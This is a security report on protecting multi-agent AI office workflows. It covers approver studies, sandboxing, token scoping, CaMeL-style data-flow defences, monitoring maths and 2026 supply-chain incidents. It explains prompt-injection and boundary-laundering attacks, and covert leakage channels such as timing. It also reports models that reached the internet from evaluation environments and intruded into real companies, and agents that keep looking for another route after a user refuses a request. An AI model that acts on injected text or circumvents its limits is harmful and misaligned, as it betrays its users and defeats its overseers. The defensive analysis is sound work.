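A delegation chain is only useful if each agent has an identity that others can verify. OAuth is designed for programs that register in advance, but a supervisor agent may start a subagent for one task and discard it a minute later. Sweeney proposes giving each agent a temporary key and keeping the real credentials on a central server, which uses them on the agent's behalf. The server can cancel all derived permissions immediately. Another proposal lets agents narrow their own tokens without contacting a server for each delegation, but this makes immediate cancellation harder.

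It is also unclear how much new technology is needed. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, recommends applying or extending existing standards. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms were designed for short delegation chains within one organisation and don't adequately control agents that delegate across several. Both may be right, since the office could probably manage its own four agents with existing standards, but an outside agent that delegates to further companies would be harder to control.

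All four documents are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols but has not endorsed these drafts. Sweeney counts several dozen drafts on the subject. In February, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published a concept paper asking organisations which standards they use for agents and what new problems they face. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since summarised the responses but is still inviting comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

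Even an agreed standard would only tell the gate which agent was making a request, not whether the request began in a stranger's letter.

### What the approver sees

A person can also be a check outside the model, and may notice a danger that no rule anticipated, but only if they see the relevant evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts usually show a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

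Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's approval decisions improve with better evidence. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth organised the same information as the third around the combined consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

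| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the reorganised screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on how several steps were linked, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

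The approver also needs to know that the action shown on the screen is the one that will be executed. Hossain and colleagues propose taking the details from the monitor's records rather than the agent's account, and checking again if anything changes after the review. In the office, the gate could treat a person's approval like the validator's, as a signed record valid for one exact email.

### Approving by habit

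Participants in that study knew their job was to review requests, and on average half of the requests were unsafe. At work, dangerous requests are rare and arrive while people are busy with something else.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to those conditions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made people less careful, but most missed the danger even early on.

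Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

These results warrant caution, partly because Anthropic was using them to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less at stake. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a strict enough classifier can catch almost anything. In a separate test, the improved classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it. Unlike a written policy, a classifier makes a judgement that an attacker may be able to influence.

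Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most prompts are probably harmless, so people could approve this many even if they read each one. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few larger decisions, although many may reject plans for reasons other than safety.

Users can also write rules in advance. Yan compared this with asking users to approve each action and with automated review, in a study where 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Those with automated review blocked 53.9%, even though the reviewer had referred all seven to them. Those who wrote rules blocked only about 40%.

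The rules did little because people chose "ask me" for 81.4% of them, leaving the decision for later. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions carried out under the rules. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might welcome without having requested it. But people also approved most of the requests to read private messages.

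### Which actions merit a person

People's attention is limited, so the office should reserve it for decisions where a person can add something. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes applying rules that forbid actions first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sending the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners make permission decisions and found that they already think partly in these terms.

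For the office, the division might look like this:

| Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Allow |
| Send a delivery notice to a listed client, without attachments | Allow if the signed approval and the policy check both pass |
| Send a payroll file outside the office | Refuse |
| Write to a new address or attach a client document | Ask a person |
| Change an agent's settings, tools or permissions | Ask a person |

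The last row matters because an agent that can change its own permissions can remove the other checks. Partly to prevent this, *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific work, always asks before its coding agents write to the user's home directory outside the project folders, where they can edit files freely.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also favours standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but would let a high reputation score count towards granting them. A sleeper can earn a high score, so the office would do better to base these permissions on the task alone.

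A refusal also has to cover the result, not just one way of achieving it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after someone denies a request. If the employee refuses to let the executor attach the payroll file, the executor might propose pasting its contents into the email or uploading it to a shared folder. If each attempt produces a new prompt, the employee may eventually approve one.

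## How far do sandboxes, narrow credentials and data-flow rules limit the damage?

The gate between the executor and the email tool checks only the executor's requests, but the code inside a component can act without making a request. For example, the scripts in the letter-formatting skill could open the payroll folder while formatting a letter, without sending the gate a request. To prevent this, the office has to restrict the skill's access so that its scripts can't reach the payroll folder.

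### Files, networks and keys

Running a component as a separate process, a program with its own memory, is the usual first step. It keeps a faulty email tool from reading the executor's memory but does little else. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MCP server started on someone's own computer typically gets all of that person's file permissions. The user approves a tool call, but the approval doesn't limit which files the server opens, so the server has ambient authority, as Hardy's compiler did.

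A container gives a program its own view of files and the network, but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker inside it has fewer shared parts to attack. Neither helps much if whoever sets it up gives it access to the whole disk or leaves known flaws unfixed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested whether models could break out of containers that had weaknesses such as configuration mistakes, and Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale.

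The office can also limit which files a component may open. Huang and colleagues looked for MCP tools that an attacker could use to get files unrelated to the tool's job. They found one in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that records versions of a project's files. The tool was meant to add files from one project, but it accepted a path to a file outside the project, and a second tool then displayed the contents. A later version fixes this.

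The researchers put each suspicious tool through three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, a hostile call had to succeed, usually by returning a planted secret.
2. With a sandbox, an ordinary call had to work.
3. With the same sandbox, the hostile call had to fail.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases, counting a case only if the sandbox had stopped the leak. The cases therefore show that file restrictions can stop such a leak without breaking the tool, but not how often they do. The researchers also inferred the proper limits for each tool themselves and didn't measure how accurate those limits were.

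Limits on outgoing connections stop a component from sending data it has read to an arbitrary address. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that every MCP server run in a container or virtual machine with read-only files by default, connections only to approved addresses, and no credentials or environment variables from the host machine. If the editor had been running under such limits, the tampered Claude Code extension could not have reached the attacker's server. The list of approved addresses has to be narrow, because if it includes a public file-sharing site, anyone with an account there can receive the office's files.

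Finally, the office can keep the mail token away from the email tool, much as the gate keeps its own token away from the executor. A small program called a proxy holds the mail token and adds it to each request it forwards to the mail service, so the proxy becomes a trusted component too. The tool can still misuse the token through the proxy, but only until the office shuts the tool down, whereas a stolen token works until it expires or someone cancels it.

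### Mailbox-hours

Suppose the office belongs to a company with 2,000 mailboxes, and the email tool has a standing token, one that doesn't expire, for all of them. A thief copies the token, and 24 hours pass before anyone cancels it. The exposure is

2,000 mailboxes × 24 hours = 48,000 mailbox-hours.

If the tool had held a 15-minute token for one mailbox, the exposure would have been 0.25 mailbox-hours (1 × 0.25), which is 192,000 times less. The narrower scope reduces it by a factor of 2,000 and the shorter token lifetime by a factor of 96.

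Limiting the token to one mailbox is more dependable than limiting it to 15 minutes. The thief can't open the other 1,999 mailboxes, but may need only a few minutes to copy the one the token opens. A short lifetime mainly helps against a thief who comes back later. In the thefts of AI keys that Wiz tracked, heavy use began only days later, long after a 15-minute token would have expired.

Short token lifetimes help less when the component is hostile, because it gets a new token whenever it has work to do. If the email tool sends 30 messages a day, each with its own 15-minute token, and the tokens don't overlap, it has access for 7.5 hours a day. The program that issues the tokens also needs lasting authority over every mailbox, so an attacker who takes it over gains all the access that the short tokens were meant to limit.

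### Labels that travel with data

None of these measures stops the executor from acting on a sentence in the supplier's letter. Data-flow rules address this by attaching a label to each value that stays with it as programs copy and combine values. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records how sensitive a value is, so that payroll figures can't go to someone without permission to see them. An integrity label records how far the office can trust a value, so that text from a stranger can't influence an action that requires trusted input. A summary of both the letter and the payroll file would be confidential and untrusted.

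For agents, the most important integrity rule is that untrusted values may supply the content of an action but must not determine the action or its recipient. Under this rule, the executor can take the delivery date from the letter, but not an instruction to attach a file or the address to write to.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2025, enforces such rules with two language models and an interpreter, ordinary code that executes a program line by line. The division between the models comes from a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which would handle the email to Dana roughly as follows:

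1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program: fetch the supplier's latest letter, extract the delivery date, look up Dana's address in the client list, send her the date.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the letter. It labels the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns a date. An instruction in the letter may mislead this model, but the model can't call anything.
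4. The interpreter stores the date with the letter's labels. The planning model doesn't see it.
5. Before the interpreter calls the email tool, a policy for that tool examines the recipient, the text and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The letter's request for the payroll file fails because the program has no step that opens the file. At worst, the letter can change the date.

The policy in step 5 is needed because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads messages in a shared channel, has the second model find Bob's email address there, and emails him. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a false address. The program then follows the plan exactly but sends the email to the attacker instead of Bob. A policy that requires recipients' addresses to come from a trusted source would block this.

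Someone has to write a policy for every tool, and *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantee depends on these policies being correct and complete. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted. If the email tool's description includes an instruction to copy in an outside address, the planning model may write that address into the program, where it would probably count as trusted. CaMeL therefore protects against hostile letters much better than against poisoned descriptions.

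### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, while completing tasks at a comparable rate. An independent test supports this only partly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. They also tested their own system, RANDORI, with its data-flow rules always on.

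| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

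The policies blocked the last few attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks and many of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish.

The office may still need the policies, even though fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded without them, because the benchmark contains many attacks that the fixed plan defeats anyway. In 97 of its 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan for that task would normally not contain, such as a payment in a task that only summarises transactions. The policies matter in the other 47, where the plan may already include the action that the attacker wants to misuse. This would often be the case in an office whose agents send mail all day.

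Policies block legitimate work because many tasks require acting on outside documents. Paying a bill, for example, requires using an amount and account number that an outsider wrote. RANDORI lets the planning model declare, before it reads any outside text, that the program may use a particular untrusted value in a sensitive action. Without this option, the number of completed tasks fell from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5 and from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus.

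RANDORI's two failures show the drawback of the option. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where a value came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program starts with a flag set, clears the flag if a customer's secret balance is low, and then sends an email if the flag is still set. When the balance is high, the program never clears the flag, so CaMeL doesn't label the flag as secret. The email then goes out and reveals that the balance is high. RANDORI's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that it prevents this kind of leak, as long as users label their data sources correctly and the plan doesn't declare exceptions.

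### Plans made in advance

CaMeL also fails some tasks even when its security policies are turned off, because the planning model has to finish writing the program before the agent reads the letter. If the letter says only "see the attached schedule" and the program has no step for opening attachments, the task fails, whereas an ordinary agent would open the schedule.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator shared among four subagents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL, without policies, reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may reduce it further.

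Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie pop-up. They report keeping up to 57% of a strong agent's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28.4% with one attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to the office, because its agent gets only one attempt at an email to Dana.

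An attacker can also influence which branch a program takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its branch for closing such notices, clicked, and arrived at a website the attacker had chosen. The fake notice triggered a branch that was already in the program, so the attacker didn't need to add a step. Two additional checks, one comparing the screen with the page's code and the other asking a second model, did not reliably stop this without also blocking harmless pages. The same could happen in the office if the program sends one message when the letter reports a delay and another when it doesn't.

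### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't secure the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One subagent read the applicant database, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator handled the summary as untrusted data but inserted it into a sentence telling another subagent what to send. That subagent's planning model treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

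When agents can write freely to each other, untrusted data that reaches one agent can influence another agent's plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents, if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass results on in their instructions, some user request will let this happen.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The office supervisor would tell the executor to "send the client the delivery date" and pass the date and address through the data channel, which the executor's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

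Tests of the remedy used 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the separate channels lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Most of the improvement came from older models. Without any defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. This benchmark therefore gives little reason to accept fewer completed tasks with the newest models. But it used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a public competition in which participants found successful injections against every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against new instructions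 doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Multi-CaMeL builds on the original interpreter, so it can also miss the dependency that Garby and colleagues found. The tests ran without policies, so they don't show how many tasks could still be completed with policies enabled.

### An email tool that copies every message

Suppose the email tool sends each message correctly but also secretly sends a copy to its developer. It could send the copy directly to the developer's server, or add the developer as a hidden recipient and let the mail service deliver it, as postmark-mcp did.

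| Measure on its own | Copy sent directly to a server | Hidden recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process, container or virtual machine | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Restricted files | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Connections only to the mail service | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Mail token held by a proxy | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| 15-minute token for one mailbox | Not stopped | Not stopped |
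| CaMeL's check before the tool call | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Recipient rule enforced by the mail service | Not stopped | Stopped |

Isolation and file restrictions don't stop a malicious email tool from copying outgoing messages to an attacker, because the executor gives the tool each message to send. A narrow token may keep the tool from reading old mail, but the tool still gets a valid token for every new message. CaMeL allows a call that lists only the intended recipient, and the tool then adds the attacker's copy in code that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't control.

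Limiting an email tool's network connections stops it from sending data directly to other servers, but the tool must still reach the mail service to work, so it can send a hidden copy of an email that way.

A recipient rule works because the mail service must be given every address it delivers to, including those for blind copies. It can compare these addresses with the permitted recipients and refuse the message if any address isn't permitted. The tool can't bypass the rule by giving the executor false information, because the service makes the comparison. The office also needs the limit on connections, because otherwise the tool could send its copy without using the mail service.

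If the rule permits every client, the tool can still copy Dana's mail to another client. A better rule permits only the recipients approved for that message. The restricted token marked "only to Dana" would carry this limit, if the mail service checks it. If the service can't, the office can do the check in its own relay between the tool and the service, and keep the mail token there.

Even the narrow rule doesn't stop the tool from using a permitted channel to leak data it is allowed to read. Suppose the developer controls the mailbox of one of the office's clients. The tool can save text from Dana's confidential mail and hide it in the next legitimate message to that client. The rule allows the message because the recipient is correct. The office could look for copied text, but the tool could encode it. The tool could also leak information through timing. If it delays each message by either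 one or two seconds, it conveys one bit per message. At 30 messages a day and seven bits per character, leaking an eight-character password would take about two days, but a long contract would take years.

Peters-Gill and colleagues connect this to the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. The problem is how to stop a program from leaking the data it has to process. They warn that traditional methods of finding and narrowing hidden channels may not be enough for agents that act strategically. The office can at least start a fresh copy of the tool, without storage, for each message, so that the tool can't carry text from one client's mail to another's. Or the office can let the gate send plain messages directly to the mail service, so that no outside developer's code reads them.

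### Closed environments that were open

All of these measures depend on the office knowing where the boundary is. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that they had been wrong about the boundaries of the environments where they tested how well their models could attack computer systems. Those environments were supposed to be cut off from the outside.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), isolation first failed between the sandboxes, which shared an environment and so were less separate than the test required.

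The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The runs involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a testing contractor. The prompt told the models that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left one open. The earliest incident happened in April, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions either.

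Other companies had the same problem with Irregular's tests. According to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), a Meta model broke into another company's systems after gaining internet access, which a Meta spokesperson blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May, according to a news report that Willison also quotes. Google said that the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real, which was after it had entered the company's systems.

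In a statement reported by Semafor, Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape". That fits Anthropic's account, in which the models used a connection that was already open. The failure is no less serious, because everyone involved had relied on a barrier that nobody had fully checked. Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Thousands of uneventful runs were poor evidence that the environment was closed, because the tasks may not have led a model to look for a way out. Trying to connect to an outside address from each test machine would have provided much better evidence.

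The office can check its own limits the same way, by trying to do what they forbid. From inside the email tool's container, someone should try to open the payroll folder, connect to an unapproved address and use an expired token. For the recipient rule, the office can adapt the three tests that Huang and colleagues used, with a harmless version of the tool that sends a hidden copy to an address the office owns. With the rule off, the copy must arrive, or the test couldn't detect a failure. With the rule on, an ordinary message must still arrive, and a message with a hidden copy must not reach the extra address. The office should repeat these tests after every change to the network, the tool or the mail settings, because any of these could reopen a blocked route.

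## How soon can monitoring detect a compromise, and what does recovery take?

Even a limit that passes its tests must leave some channels open, and a compromised component can misuse them. The office will detect the misuse only if something records what the component does and someone reads the record in time.

### What a compromise leaves behind

The gate can record each tool call with its arguments, such as the recipient and attachments. The operating system can record which files a component changes and which programs it starts. The network can record where the component connects and how much data it sends. The agent's software can record any change to a tool's description.

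A single log may not show an attack. With postmark-mcp, a log of the executor's calls would have listed one recipient for each email, while the mail service's log would have listed two. Investigators would have had to compare the two logs to detect the theft.

Detection also depends on when the monitor is running. In May 2026 attackers put malware in Durable Task, a Microsoft package on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. The security company StepSecurity ran the package under its own monitoring product, which recorded connections only to PyPI's addresses during installation. When a program loaded the package, the malware contacted the attackers' server, downloaded more code and started several processes. A monitor that covered only the installation would have recorded nothing unusual.

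### Keeping the log out of reach

A hostile email tool that writes its own log can leave out the hidden copy. The gate, the operating system and the mail service should therefore write the records and send them immediately to a separate machine. They should be able to add entries there but not change or delete them.

The log machine can make later tampering visible by storing a hash with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous hash:

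hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash to hide the change. An attacker who controls the log machine can do this, so the office should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else. The hashes don't reveal events that nobody recorded, so an unexpected gap in the log should also raise an alarm.

Each log entry should name the task and the agent behind the action, because several agents may share one account. Entries should not contain passwords or tokens, because an attacker who reads the log could use them. The Cursor attacker found working credentials in records of old agent sessions.

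### Rules, statistics and language models

A fixed rule might raise an alarm whenever the email tool connects to anything except the mail service. Such a rule takes few resources and its alarms are easy to explain, but someone has to foresee the danger. Hossain and colleagues' monitor relies on such rules and caught 89.2% of violating requests.

Statistical anomaly detection learns what is normal and flags departures from it, so nobody has to list the possible attacks. Suppose the email tool sends 30 messages on an average day, and the office sets an alarm at 45. A thief who sends ten extra messages on an average day won't set it off. If the tool has sent a thief a copy of every message since the office installed it, the detector will treat the copies as normal. A busy week may also set off the alarm when nothing is wrong.

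He and colleagues used a related statistical method, attention classifiers, which caught 77–90% of malicious messages. These classifiers learned from labelled examples of bad messages, not from one system's normal traffic.

A language model can compare an action with the employee's request and may detect a danger that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, for example, blocked 89.0% of planted dangerous commands. But the model reads text that an attacker may have written. The office can limit its input to the request and the exact action. This gives the attacker less opportunity to manipulate the model, but it also removes context that may be needed to judge the action.

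These detection rates come from different attacks, so they don't show which method is best. They also reveal little about how useful the alarms would be in a real deployment, where hostile calls are much rarer than in a test.

### Ten hostile calls in a million

Suppose the company with 2,000 mailboxes makes a million tool calls a month, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% are correct. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours, roughly a month's work for one person.

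In general, if h is the share of calls that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate calls that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = dh / (dh + f(1 − h)).

For half the alarms to be correct, f must be about as small as dh, which here means nine false alarms per million calls. The lowest false-alarm rate that He and colleagues measured for messages was 7%. A detector that wrongly flagged legitimate calls at that rate would raise about 70,000 false alarms a month.

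The company could instead raise alarms only for rare actions that can do serious harm, such as sending an attachment to a new address, requesting a new token or changing an agent's settings. Suppose 2,000 of the million calls involve such actions, including 8 of the 10 hostile calls. The same detector then raises about 7 correct alarms and 2 false ones. The company misses about 3 hostile calls instead of 1, but someone can investigate every alarm properly.

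This estimate is probably too favourable, because unusual legitimate actions look more like attacks than routine ones do. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of these unusual actions, it would raise about 100 false alarms. Checking both the false and the true alarms would still take only about 18 hours.

The company can also discover a compromise without catching every hostile call. If all ten come from one component and the detector has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. A less sensitive setting with fewer false alarms may therefore be enough. This reasoning fails if all ten calls evade the detector in the same way, or if the first call does all the damage.

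A decoy can produce even fewer false alarms. The office could leave a fake mail token in the project folder and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries to use it, since no legitimate task would. An attacker's agent would probably find it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. GitGuardian used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents try to break into systems. In every run where the agent investigated a simulated code repository, it found eight of nine planted credentials, including one a developer had supposedly deleted. But the model then declined to use them, so a decoy would have raised no alarm in that case.

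### Detection time against damage time

In early November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a real attack that used ARTEX. According to Help Net Security, the agent searched GitHub, found an application's leaked secret and used it to log in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from the victim's store of keys and passwords. Along the way, some requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, and the agent corrected this in about 28 seconds. The FBI reported that other intrusions took up to three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. A company that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop attacks this fast.

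How much a quick alarm helps depends on the kind of harm:

| What the hostile component does | What an alarm ten minutes later can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Changes a project file | Restore an earlier copy, ideally before anyone relies on the change |
| Copies every outgoing email | Protect later emails |
| Sends one email to a stranger | Nothing for that email, unless the gate has held it back |
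| Copies the payroll file | Stop further copying and warn the people affected |
| Copies a mail token | Cancel the token, perhaps before the thief uses it |

The office can't take back a copied secret, but it can sometimes make the secret useless. If detecting the theft of a token takes 31 minutes and cancelling the token takes another 20, a thief who starts using it after five minutes has 46 minutes of access. A thief who waits four days, as happened with one of the keys Wiz tracked, gets no access. But the contents of the payroll file stay useful to a thief for years.

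Delaying an action gives the office time to stop it. The gate could hold emails to new addresses for 30 minutes, but this works only if an alarm blocks the email automatically or someone always responds within that time. Automatic blocking is practical only when there are few false alarms. If each of the 1,000 false alarms suspended a tool for ten minutes, the company would lose about 167 hours of tool use a month, compared with 20 minutes if there were two false alarms.

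### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, on PyPI under the package's real name. PyPI quarantined the first, version 1.26.1, after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The quarantine blocked that file but did not stop the attacker from publishing another. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes.

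TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. At that rate, there would be about 150 downloads of the first release alone and nearly 190 of both. The true number could differ considerably. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* notes that the public figures cover the whole project and don't count installations of the two hostile versions. The article also claims that lock files, which record the exact versions a project uses, would not have helped. This is too strong, because a project locked to version 1.26.0 would not have installed either hostile release.

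The package kept working normally while the hostile code ran. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* explains that the code used a file that Python reads whenever it starts. Any Python program on the machine could therefore trigger the theft, even one that never used agent-framework. The code searched for passwords and keys in credential files and in the settings of up to 300 other running programs, then sent what it found to an outside address in one request.

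The stealer labeled this traffic "telemetry", the usual word for routine reports on how software is running. A monitor that relied on the label might have ignored the traffic, but one that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked it. The new startup file in the second release was another visible sign, though it was only 23 bytes long.

The stealer also requested new tokens. Cloud providers issue short-lived tokens to approved machines and build jobs, which they can recognise without a stored password. The code tried to get tokens this way on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the second release also tried with GitHub's build service. StepSecurity cautioned that nobody had confirmed that any of these requests succeeded.

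PyPI stopped both releases within about 41 minutes of the first upload, but the source repository stayed closed for much longer. Microsoft (2026) stated on 25 November that both uploads were unauthorised and that it would keep the repository closed until it was confident that reopening was safe. According to *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, it reopened the repository on 30 November, 13 days after the attack. Microsoft had found the malicious code in the published packages but not in the source. This finding points to the publishing process, but neither it nor the early analyses explained how the attacker got permission to publish.

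### Why deleting the package is not enough

Suppose the email tool's developer installed version 1.26.2 at 10:00, and the stealer obtained a token valid for one hour. At 10:20 the developer deletes the package and changes every password, but the token still works until 11:00. If the developer had changed the passwords before deleting the package, the stealer could have copied the new ones too.

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which makes software for managing development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system that can request new tokens "is itself a credential". An attacker who can still run code on it can request another token after the first expires. An attacker who stole a token with enough permissions might also have registered a new identity with the cloud provider, which would still work after the password change.

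According to IT-Administrator, the agent-framework stealer worked only while its files remained among the installed Python packages. But StepSecurity found that a malicious version of another package, mrmustard, set up three separate ways to keep running after the package was removed. One was a task that ran every 15 minutes.

ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments completely and replace all credentials within reach, because returning to a clean version was not enough. The order of the work also matters:

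1. The developer isolates the affected machine from the network before running Python again. This includes pip, the usual program for installing and removing Python packages, because pip runs in Python and would start the stealer.
2. From a clean machine, the developer revokes the tokens, keys and passwords that the stealer could have reached, starting with those that can publish software or create new credentials. If a service can't cancel a token it has issued, the developer removes the permissions of the account behind it until the token expires.
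3. The developer reviews which machines and build jobs may request new tokens and what those tokens permit. Any unfamiliar identity may belong to the attacker.
4. The developer rebuilds the machine from a clean copy of the operating system, with agent-framework fixed at version 1.26.0, and only then gives it new credentials.
5. The developer looks for damage elsewhere, including changes to source code, unfamiliar logins and packages published since the infection. If a hostile version of the email tool went out, the office has to start its own recovery.

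The industry site NHIMG recommends nearly the same order for a similar campaign on PyPI. Revocation comes before rebuilding because rebuilding takes hours, and the thief can use the old credentials until they are revoked. Starting a new copy of an agent, as DynaTrust does, covers only part of the fourth step.

Attacks on other Microsoft projects show that the second step can be hard to complete. In June 2026 the company temporarily removed some of its GitHub repositories after an attack put credential-stealing code in 73 of its open-source projects, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. StepSecurity found that the compromised account belonged to a contributor whose credentials the attackers had already used in an attack on PyPI on 19 May. Perhaps nobody had replaced all the stolen credentials, or perhaps the contributor did replace them but then opened an infected project in an AI coding tool,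 which gave the attackers new ones.

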